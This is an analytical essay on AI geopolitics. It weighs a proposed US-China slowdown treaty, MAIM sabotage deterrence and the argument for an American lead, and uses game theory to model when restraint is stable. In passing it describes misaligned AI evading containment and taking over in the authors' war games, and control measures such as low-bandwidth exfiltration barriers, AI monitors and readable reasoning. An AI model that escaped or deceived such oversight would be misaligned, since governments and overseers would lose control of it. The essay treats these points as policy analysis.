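The authors' most unusual demand is for "total research transparency". Companies would publish their training code and methods, along with live logs of all activity in the data centres where they train models. They would keep secret only some of their data and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, so that terrorists could not copy a model and remove its safeguards.

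Kokotajlo prefers public logs to ordinary inspection because a company that expects auditors once a month can cheat between visits. A small team of auditors might also mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research. Rival companies would read public logs too, and would have good reason to complain. Publication would also help other firms and countries catch up, so that no single company or government controlled all the best systems.

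The authors also hope that companies will invest less in discoveries they have to give away. This probably wouldn't slow research much by itself. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the freedom to publish attracts researchers, and that DeepMind and the early OpenAI had to offer it to recruit them. According to the commenter, Romeo Dean, a co-author, agreed on a podcast and said that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

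Published methods would also reach covert projects, the secret programmes on undeclared chips. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the scenario's co-authors gives rough personal estimates of the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public | AI progress that covert projects could use |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish almost all code and methods | 90% | 38% |
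| Isolated auditors release redacted reports | 40% | 24% |
| Isolated auditors send out little more than a yes or no | 0% | 7% |

The co-author would accept the larger leak because governments can guard chips much better than ideas. Companies would also have less reason to pay for safety research, since competitors could copy it, so governments would have to subsidise it.

Access to data centres could also allow surveillance of their users. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that most business and politics would pass through AI, and governments could physically read nearly all of it. The plan's guarantee that companies will not store users' conversations covers only fairly weak models, running on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. The cap on computing without that protection is the equivalent of 100 billion H100 chips. The plan would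 also ban new advanced models that anyone can download and run privately. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work without the ban and with far more private use. He also conceded that the two powers could start with the plan and drop its privacy rules later.

### The long pause

In the mid-2030s, the models match the best human experts in essentially every profession, and the two countries stop raising the limit on capability. The limit is set there in the belief that people could still contain such systems even if the systems' goals were wrong. The data centres' outside connections would have so little bandwidth that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Up to billions of copies of the models would work on alignment. If they had not solved it by 2040, the pause could continue.

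AI systems would stop becoming more capable, but companies could keep making copies of them, and the plan's economic benefits would come from these copies. An AI that can do any expert's job is in effect a cheap, fast worker, and the number of such workers could double once or twice a year as factories made more chips and robots. In the scenario, output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a government dividend.

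*Additional research for Plan A*, the group's list of open questions, acknowledges that mainstream economists expect growth to stay at about 3 per cent a year. The disagreement matters for the treaty because growth is supposed to keep governments in it. If AI brought only modest growth, governments would lose much less by leaving.

Alexander notes that very fast growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese would rise by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰, or about nine, in ten years. The countries in the scenario therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping and trading rights to compute and robots. A deal about training AI would by then have become a deal about how fast each economy may grow, and the two rivals would have much more to agree on.

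### Destroying the new data centres

Letting companies build more chips also makes the deal more dangerous if it fails. Kokotajlo imagines two countries that are a year away from superintelligence when they sign in 2029. If the deal collapsed in 2033, after four more years of chips and research, they might be only a month away. Critics call the extra compute "dry tinder". A government could even sign the treaty planning to build data centres under its protection for several years, then leave when it was ready to race.

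Under the proposal, data centres built after the deal would become unusable if it collapsed. One method is a kill switch. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Governments may not trust a device that someone could hack, so the proposal also includes a cruder method. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each power could easily seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably wreck the chips before they left.

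The co-author argues that sites further from the rival would be worse, because the two sides might fight over them, the owner might successfully defend them, or the rival might decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble. Both countries would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage", in roughly the proportions they held before the deal, to use if the deal ended.

Suppose the treaty has a rule that if either country leaves, both must return to the amount of compute they had when they signed. In an example with invented figures, the United States starts with ten units and China with three, and they later have 1,000 and 600. Without the rule, China could leave with 60% as much compute as the United States, up from 30% at signing. Because the rule would return them to ten and three, neither would gain by waiting for a good moment to leave, and both would lose an industry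 their economies had come to depend on.

Both countries, however, would keep everything they had learned from years of published research, so the United States would recover its lead in chips but not its lead in methods. Kokotajlo thinks Washington would lose little by this, because he assumes that Chinese intelligence already gets most of what American companies know.

### Whether anyone would press the button

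The paper calls this arrangement mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would work as well. A country under nuclear attack can be expected to retaliate. But if a country saw its rival start an intelligence explosion and attacked the rival's data centres, the rival would destroy its data centres in return, wrecking its economy. The rival might therefore bet that the country would not attack.

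Kokotajlo replied that destruction is deliberately expensive, so that governments will use it only against something they fear even more, such as a rival about to gain complete dominance. If it were cheap, they would threaten it over tariffs. He accepted that the bluff could fail. A new American president might decide that superintelligence was now safe to build, and other governments might be worried but not enough to act. He still considers this better than an unrestricted race, since everyone would have had several years to study the evidence.

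His reply works best early on. The gains from AI are meant to hold the deal together, but as they grow, punishing a violation would do more economic damage. The damage to both economies would be greatest by the late 2030s, when the stock of chips would be largest and a renewed race would be fastest, and a government thinking of cheating would know this.

The LessWrong critique adds that nuclear deterrence depends on an unmistakable signal. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a panel of experts who disagreed with each other would have to decide whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also destroy the chips for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended on them less than its rival's did. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman fears that exposed data centres would tempt each side to strike first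 in a crisis or after a false alarm. Nuclear forces avoid some of this danger because enough of them would survive an attack to retaliate.

Friedman also complains that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and ignores their interests. Kokotajlo is open to other hosts and expects several countries to want the role. Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might get part-ownership and be able to see what the data centres were doing. But hosts would also gain the power to destroy the chips on their soil, and Kokotajlo thinks it quite possible that negotiations would fail over who holds this power.

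### Why the authors do not want to go slower

Alexander argues that a deal which moved too slowly would probably collapse before it achieved anything. He cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties, which lasted decades but ended in 2026. A covert project with a small hidden stock of chips might need only a little over a decade to produce something dangerous. As chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and no inspectorate could keep watch at that point. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. His co-author Thomas Larsen gives a similar figure in Axios' *First look* (2026), "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

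The co-author cares more about what happens during the delay than about how long it lasts. Safety research on one kind of AI may not help much with the next. Researchers would have learned little about today's language models from a long pause before the transformer was invented. A delay is more useful if researchers can study advanced systems and use them as assistants.

Spare compute could also help keep AI reasoning readable. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people can check for signs of bad intent. Future models may reason more efficiently in a form that nobody can read. If the United States and China could monitor each other, they could ban unreadable reasoning and use more chips to make up for the lost efficiency, even if readable reasoning needed ten times as many. They could not do this while racing each other, because each would need those chips to keep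 up.

One co-author estimates a 95 per cent chance of a great future if the plan is carried out well for ten years, 50 per cent after ten years of crude limits on compute, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are personal guesses. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even under the plan.

The group's war games offer a little more evidence. In about ten of roughly 100 games, the players began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like this one. These games went better on average than those that began in a race. In about two of the ten, the players limited compute without monitoring its use. Researchers made little progress on alignment, a new administration lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The games show how such a plan could fail, but they are weak evidence of how often it would, because the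 group that wrote the plan also ran the games.

The plan could still collapse. One author estimates a roughly 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown will break down or seriously degrade within ten years, which is about how long the scenario needs it to last.

### Why China might accept

Kokotajlo admits that Chinese leaders probably don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously, and that they probably think time is on their side. As long as they hold these views, he expects them to refuse a joint slowdown. They might change their minds after more incidents in which AI escapes control, or if they realise that the American advantage in chips would bring the United States to superintelligence first and that even six months behind could be too long. An enforced tie would then be better for them than a probable defeat.

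The LessWrong critique gives reasons to doubt that Beijing will see things this way. It puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months in the summer of 2026, and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A rising power may not believe it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history to save it. Kokotajlo conceded that the argument weakens if China catches up, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, as any country that is falling behind does.

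By the same reasoning, the country that is ahead has less reason to want a slowdown. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would benefit from a treaty that slowed everyone else while it secretly sped up. The proposed treaty would address this worry through inspections and by letting the United States keep its lead in compute throughout. Its proponents also argue that Americans have their own reasons to sign, because a race could start a war or give a president or a company's chief executive an army of superintelligent systems with which to end American democracy.

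Another commenter on the announcement objected that the plan treats "China" as one actor. The plan, they said, might make ordinary Chinese people much richer while weakening the leaders who would have to approve it. Someone else replied that losing the race to the United States would be worse for those leaders. This may be true, but the argument then depends again on whether they expect to lose.

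### Who decides when the ceiling rises

Alexander describes a ceiling that both countries raise together, but the scenario has no voting rule, court or council to decide when to raise it. In Kokotajlo's even looser account, the countries agree to let each other see what they are doing and argue about everything else case by case.

In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. The discovery could be very profitable, but pre-release safety tests would no longer reveal what a model might later learn to do. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain, shout and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States does the same.

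The LessWrong critic considers this deal incomplete. Countries usually sign agreements so that fixed procedures, such as those for disputes at the World Trade Organization, replace some of the bargaining. Here the United States and China would make their economies vulnerable to each other without knowing what would stop a dispute from escalating to mutual destruction. The critic asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", and suspects that the omission is deliberate, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would rarely suit Beijing.

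Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but still thought transparency and the threat of destruction were better than neither. He compared the arrangement to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials distrusted each other but coordinated constantly. The critic replied that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing, because they would be exchanging a vague and uncertain danger from AI for a definite one from their main rival.

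The critic's argument is stronger. The two powers can deadlock under either plan, but the halt draft then keeps its limits in place, while this plan lets a disputed technique go ahead unless the country that fears it can apply enough pressure. Kokotajlo acknowledges this when he predicts that moderately frightening work will continue and only the most frightening will stop. His greatest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake, most likely in the first years, when they know least.

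A commenter described a more mundane failure, in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset and its model seems slightly cleverer than before. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter with India, companies elsewhere have copied the method, and no president wants a confrontation over a small change in a safety score. The commenter doubted that regulation of this kind could slow progress by more than half.

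### Dismantling chip production instead

The same commenter proposed that the two powers use their political will to destroy the means of making AI chips. They would scrap many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the lithography machines, and disperse the teams who know how to build them. Governments are better at controlling large physical objects than at judging research papers. The commenter estimated that if the deal then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another.

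One of the authors replied that this might be as good as their plan or better, but worried mainly about a covert project with around 100,000 chips. Such a project would matter little while the open projects stayed well ahead of it, but if they had stopped, it might slowly improve its algorithms and reach superintelligence alone. The commenter answered that chips tend to fail after about five years of use, that spies would probably find the project, and that a hidden AI would struggle to seize power in a world with few robots and little compute for it to take over. The question is unsettled, and the authors say the answer is not obvious from their own models.

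The two also value delay differently. The commenter thinks the world may become more peaceful and democratic over a century, and so better able to build AI safely. The authors don't expect any deal to last that long, and think the attempt would sacrifice decades of medical and economic benefits.

Davidson suggests a compromise in which the two countries stop building data centres but let algorithms improve. If this deal broke down, nobody would have a stockpile of new chips, and building one would take time. *Additional research for Plan A* says that limits on compute would also be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo called the idea very reasonable but preferred his own. He argued that algorithms, unlike data centres, cannot be destroyed once they exist, and that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger numbers of the familiar kind. Without new chips, developers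 would also have less computing power to spare for designs that are safer but less efficient.

### Starting at home

Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it asks China for a deal. Beijing would take the request more seriously from a government that had already accepted some of the burden, and the United States would have the benefits of regulation even if negotiations dragged on. *Additional research for Plan A* gives another reason to start early, which is that covert projects become much more worrying once AI is speeding up AI research.

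He suggests requiring the leading companies to use about 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. He expects China to catch up only a little, if at all, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones that slowing the American companies would slow them too.

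## The case for deterrence or a national lead instead of a treaty

A halt or a joint slowdown requires two rival governments to sign an agreement and then admit each other's inspectors for years. Some strategists think the United States and China will hold each other back without a treaty, because each can threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects. Others think the United States should use its lead to reach superintelligence before China does.

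### Restraint by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposed the best-known deterrence scheme, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who co-founded the data company Scale AI.

A state that alone controlled a superintelligence could design new weapons faster than anyone could answer them, and might even disable other countries' nuclear forces. No promise of peaceful use would reassure Beijing or Moscow. If the state lost control of its creation, they would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have reason to wreck the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. The attacks would escalate in steps, so that each gave warning of the next:

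1. Intelligence agencies spy on the rival's AI projects.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate about artificial superintelligence (ASI), lists still more extreme steps, including assassinating leading researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States so that the electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks China would be far less likely to take these steps than to launch cyberattacks.

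The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack. Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival has harmed anyone. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case and that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, because a government that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back, whoever the saboteur might be. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, though Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons.

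The joint slowdown also relies on each side being able to destroy the other's data centres, but both governments would agree to this in advance, whereas under MAIM each would decide for itself when to attack.

### Keeping AI from terrorists and rogue states

Threats of sabotage do little to deter a terrorist group, which has no data centre to lose and may need only a copy of someone else's model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a separate non-proliferation policy. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, guard model weights against theft, and make sure developers build in safeguards against misuse. Like the NPT, this policy would let the leading powers keep capabilities they deny to others. The United States and China could both support it without agreeing about superintelligence, since an engineered epidemic would threaten them both.

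The two policies conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. Delaney concludes that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. An American company would have to leave its most valuable work open to Chinese spies, who could copy it as easily as sabotage it.

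### Whether a rival would see the danger in time

For MAIM to work, states must be able to tell when a rival has crossed a given line. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing that line where AI systems do AI research entirely on their own, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that spies could identify that point. They can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Arnold imagines American agencies seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attacking. They might also miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Each government would have reason to understate its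 progress, and neither could easily tell whether the other's spies were watching for danger or stealing designs.

The warning could also come too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, argues that AI systems might go from automated research to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

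But AI research changes gradually, so a shift in it is harder to notice than a blackout. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering. An outsider would struggle to judge when the remaining human researchers no longer mattered. Delaney adds that a government could expand its computing power so gradually that no single step seemed worth attacking. Arnold's doubts therefore seem justified as long as governments rely on spies alone. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they want governments to add inspections.

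### Whether sabotage would work

Data centres are currently easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the largest contain billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to be easily housed underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

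Attacking one of the two leading powers at home would be much harder. Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He made the same case earlier with two colleagues. The victim could also move its work into hardened sites or spread training across many places.

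Delaney suggests that China could sabotage American AI without destroying anything, by hiding malicious code in training runs or merely claiming to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own models for military purposes, the uses that would give it a decisive advantage.

Better defences around AI projects could make deterrence more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if these projects became resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend on missiles alone. A government would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.)

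Another problem, Mazarr's colleagues argue, is that a determined government might as well continue its AI programme, since it would lose the programme by giving it up just as it would in a successful attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such a government would still have to spend heavily on defences, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply is a good reason to expect sabotage to slow a race, but a weaker reason to expect it to prevent superintelligence.

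### Whether threats would lead to war

Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. He and his colleagues call the result "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A country that expected an attack would also want to finish building a superintelligence quickly, because it might be able to prevent the attack.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that either power would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that either government might take a similar risk if it saw an intelligence explosion under way. The leading country could also start a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider wars to secure the advantages of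 AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race, and that without MAIM frightened governments would still attack, with less warning and worse information. Under MAIM, they would discuss their red lines in advance and escalate in recognisable steps. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unrestricted race, but it does not show that threats are safer than a treaty.

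Mazarr doubts that either side will face such a moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country suddenly gains total dominance. He proposes that both powers promise not to attack each other's AI, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and prepare society for accidents and misuse. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr would also disperse and conceal parts of the AI industry to protect them from attack, which would make them harder for treaty inspectors to find.

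Delaney gives a rough probability for each step of the argument. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence at 70 per cent. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The figures are personal judgements, and the last two are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

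### Deterrence as a step towards a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium that relies on promises, because armed forces want many of the capabilities it would ban and, without checks, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could lead to an agreement that governments could enforce. A government that fears sabotage has reason to let inspectors confirm that its data centres are harmless, and to demand the same of its rival. Delaney adds that if China feared superintelligence enough to attack American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own projects.

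Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI and favour a halt, also think a period of mutual threats might lead to one. They compare four possible paths by the level of risk they see in each:

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian or other harmful rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
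| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate each path on the assumption that it comes about, so the halt's low scores don't account for how hard a halt would be to achieve. They list that difficulty separately.

Deterrence and a treaty partly overlap. The halt draft lets its parties sabotage or bomb a forbidden project, so it includes much of MAIM's threat. It adds written limits and inspections, which would give governments better evidence before they acted. Without agreed limits, governments would have only the threat of sabotage.

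### The argument for staying ahead

Supporters of a national lead do not want a rival to have this power over American AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He fears that a dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent. He also thinks an early treaty would be unstable because cheating would be too tempting. A country that secretly began an intelligence explosion might gain a decisive advantage before the others could respond.

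Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead makes AI safer. In a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to work on alignment. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous fault and still be in front, while a country two months ahead cannot. He does want an international agreement eventually, but only after the United States has won and is strong enough to set up a safety regime on its own terms.

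Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that stopped competing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him as writing in early 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help to build better AI.

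The pursuit of a national lead also has support in government and industry. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg and Amodei run companies that stand to gain from such a policy, so their support is weaker evidence than a disinterested party's would be.

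Supporters of deterrence or a national lead have three strong objections to a treaty. First, it might restrain only the countries that honor it. China's closed political system makes its AI companies harder to infiltrate than American ones, and whistleblowers and journalists would probably expose a covert American project sooner than a Chinese one. Second, a halt would erase an American lead. Third, people would die during the delay from diseases that faster development might have cured. Amodei thinks AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years.

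Pursuing a national lead requires no trust in Beijing and no new international body. It could start immediately, whereas a treaty would take years to negotiate and might fail.

### Whether a race would defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China has a strong reason to fight before the United States gets it. A race would also leave less time for alignment, and the winning government could become too powerful for its own citizens to restrain. The race becomes more dangerous as the expected advantage grows, but if the advantage is small, there is little reason to take the risk.

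*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* applies the same reasoning to Aschenbrenner. He assumes that China would not attack first, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. He also assumes that Washington would use its lead to work on safety, although the current administration has shown little concern about alignment. This last assumption seems the weakest, because officials who had argued for years that every month mattered would find it hard to give up six months of their lead when victory seemed close.

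Barnett and Scher list seven things an American project would have to do: keep the lead, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, keep the AI under control, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent a seizure of power at home. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of achieving all seven would be about 21 per cent. The 80 per cent is invented to illustrate how quickly moderate risks add up.

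Other critics doubt that a lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage. An article in Lawfare argues that military technologies have always spread quickly to other capable countries, and that AI will spread faster still. The competition would then have no end, and a temporary lead would bring little benefit. An analysis that RAND published in July 2026 suggests that a country that fell behind at first could pull ahead later if it coped better with accidents and disruption. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects expert views that differ on how AI would affect the nuclear balance. One contributor, James Fearon, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the measures a country could take to protect its nuclear forces. If he is right, countries have much less military reason to race or to sabotage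 each other's AI projects.

These arguments show that a race is dangerous, but not that the United States would be safe if it slowed down alone. Much depends on whether China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". If he is right, the United States could provoke China into racing by trying to beat it. A later section examines China's aims.

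### The facts in dispute

Supporters of the three approaches expect different things of the technology and of each other's governments:

| Question | Treaty | Deterrence | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers control a superintelligence? | Not with present methods | Perhaps not, especially if AI designs its own successors | Probably, if a lead gives them extra time |
| Can rivals see what the other is building? | Yes, with inspectors | Well enough with spies, and better with inspectors | Not well enough to rely on a treaty |
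| Will AI development stay in a few large, exposed sites? | Yes, for long enough to count and monitor the chips | Yes, for long enough to threaten them | It matters less, if the leader can protect its own sites |
| Would China hold back? | Yes, if it could check that the United States did too | Yes, if it feared sabotage | Not reliably |

Early trials of inspection methods would help answer some of these questions before governments had to choose. It is harder to test safely whether developers can control a superintelligence, and a mistake could be irreversible.

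All three approaches depend on the speed of an intelligence explosion, but the case for a national lead depends on the most specific assumption about it. Progress would have to be fast enough for a small lead to become decisive before China could catch up or attack, yet slow enough for the leader to notice a dangerous fault and stop to fix it. For deterrence, progress only has to be slow enough for a rival to notice and act. For a treaty, it has to be slow enough for inspectors to detect a violation while governments still have time to agree on a response.

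## Whether restraint can be each side's best choice

Each government has to choose whether to limit its advanced AI development or continue it, and the better choice depends on what its rival does and how dangerous a race would be. Game theory can show which assumptions would make restraint stable, but it can't establish whether those assumptions are true.

### Two states and four outcomes

Suppose two states each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 5 points. If at least one state races, there is a catastrophe with probability p, in which case each gets −20. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 10 and the loser gets −5. A state that races alone is then certain to win, while two racing states have equal chances. The figures are invented, but they are enough to show how the choice changes as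 p rises.

| What happens | Symbol | A state's expected payoff | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | T, for temptation | 10(1 − p) − 20p | 7 | 1 |
| Both hold back | R, for reward | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both race | P, for punishment | 2.5(1 − p) − 20p | 0.25 | −4.25 |
| It holds back alone | S, for sucker | −5(1 − p) − 20p | −6.5 | −9.5 |

At p = 0.1, racing is better whatever the rival does. It brings 7 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 0.25 instead of −6.5 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.25 each, although they would have got 5 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to hold back does not solve it, because each state would gain by breaking its promise.

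*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses security. It fits a government that fears only its rival, because it leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do. With this measure, no increase in the danger of catastrophe could make restraint worthwhile.

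As p rises, racing alone becomes less attractive, and at p = 1/6 it is worth 5, the same as mutual restraint. Above that, neither state gains by racing alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But mutual racing is an equilibrium too. At p = 0.3, a state whose rival races gets −4.25 by racing and −9.5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call it a trust dilemma and argue that the contest over superintelligence is one.

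*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a general formula for the crossover. Measured from the outcome in which nobody builds superintelligence, it is

p = gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

In the worked example this is 5 ÷ (5 + 25), or 1/6. According to the essay, a 10 per cent risk is enough to make restraint an equilibrium if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent is enough if it is 99 times as bad. A commenter replied that a leader who hoped superintelligence would cure ageing might value winning far more. If winning were worth 30 points instead of 10, restraint would not be an equilibrium until p reached one half.

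In the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, cooperation becomes more stable, but both countries may still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative existential risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

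### How much trust restraint needs

A state that fears catastrophe must still judge whether its rival will hold back. Let q be the chance that the rival races. At p = 0.3, holding back is worth 5(1 − q) − 9.5q and racing is worth 1(1 − q) − 4.25q. Holding back is better only if q is below about 43 per cent.

The limit rises with the danger, from 14 per cent at p = 0.2 to 73 per cent at p = 0.5. The crossover at p = 1/6 does not depend on how bad losing is, because a state whose rival is holding back cannot lose the race. Once a state doubts its rival, however, a worse loss lowers the limit. If losing took away 15 points instead of 5, the limit at p = 0.3 would drop from 43 to 31 per cent. Two governments that fear AI equally may therefore be able to cooperate if they are on good terms but not if they are bitter enemies.

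*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that racing is the only rational strategy, however terrible the catastrophe, because all players bear the cost equally and it cancels out when each compares its options. In the worked example, the cost cancels only if the rival is certain to race. The term −20p then appears in both of a state's payoffs, and racing is better by 7.5(1 − p). If the rival holds back, the cost doesn't cancel, because the state can prevent the catastrophe by holding back too. The argument therefore works if somebody will build superintelligence regardless, which is what a treaty is meant to prevent.

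The cancellation also depends on the second racer adding no danger. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent when one state races. If a second racer raised that chance above about 53 per cent, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced.

The two states may not be evenly matched, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a choice between pausing and racing in which a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing catastrophe. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, particularly if it was ahead. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. It shows the smallest loss from catastrophe that would lead a state to pause, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

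| The state's position | It pauses if its rival pauses | It pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Ahead, with an 88% chance of winning on equal terms | Any cost | 1.4 |
| Behind, with a 12% chance | 3.6 | 16.4 |

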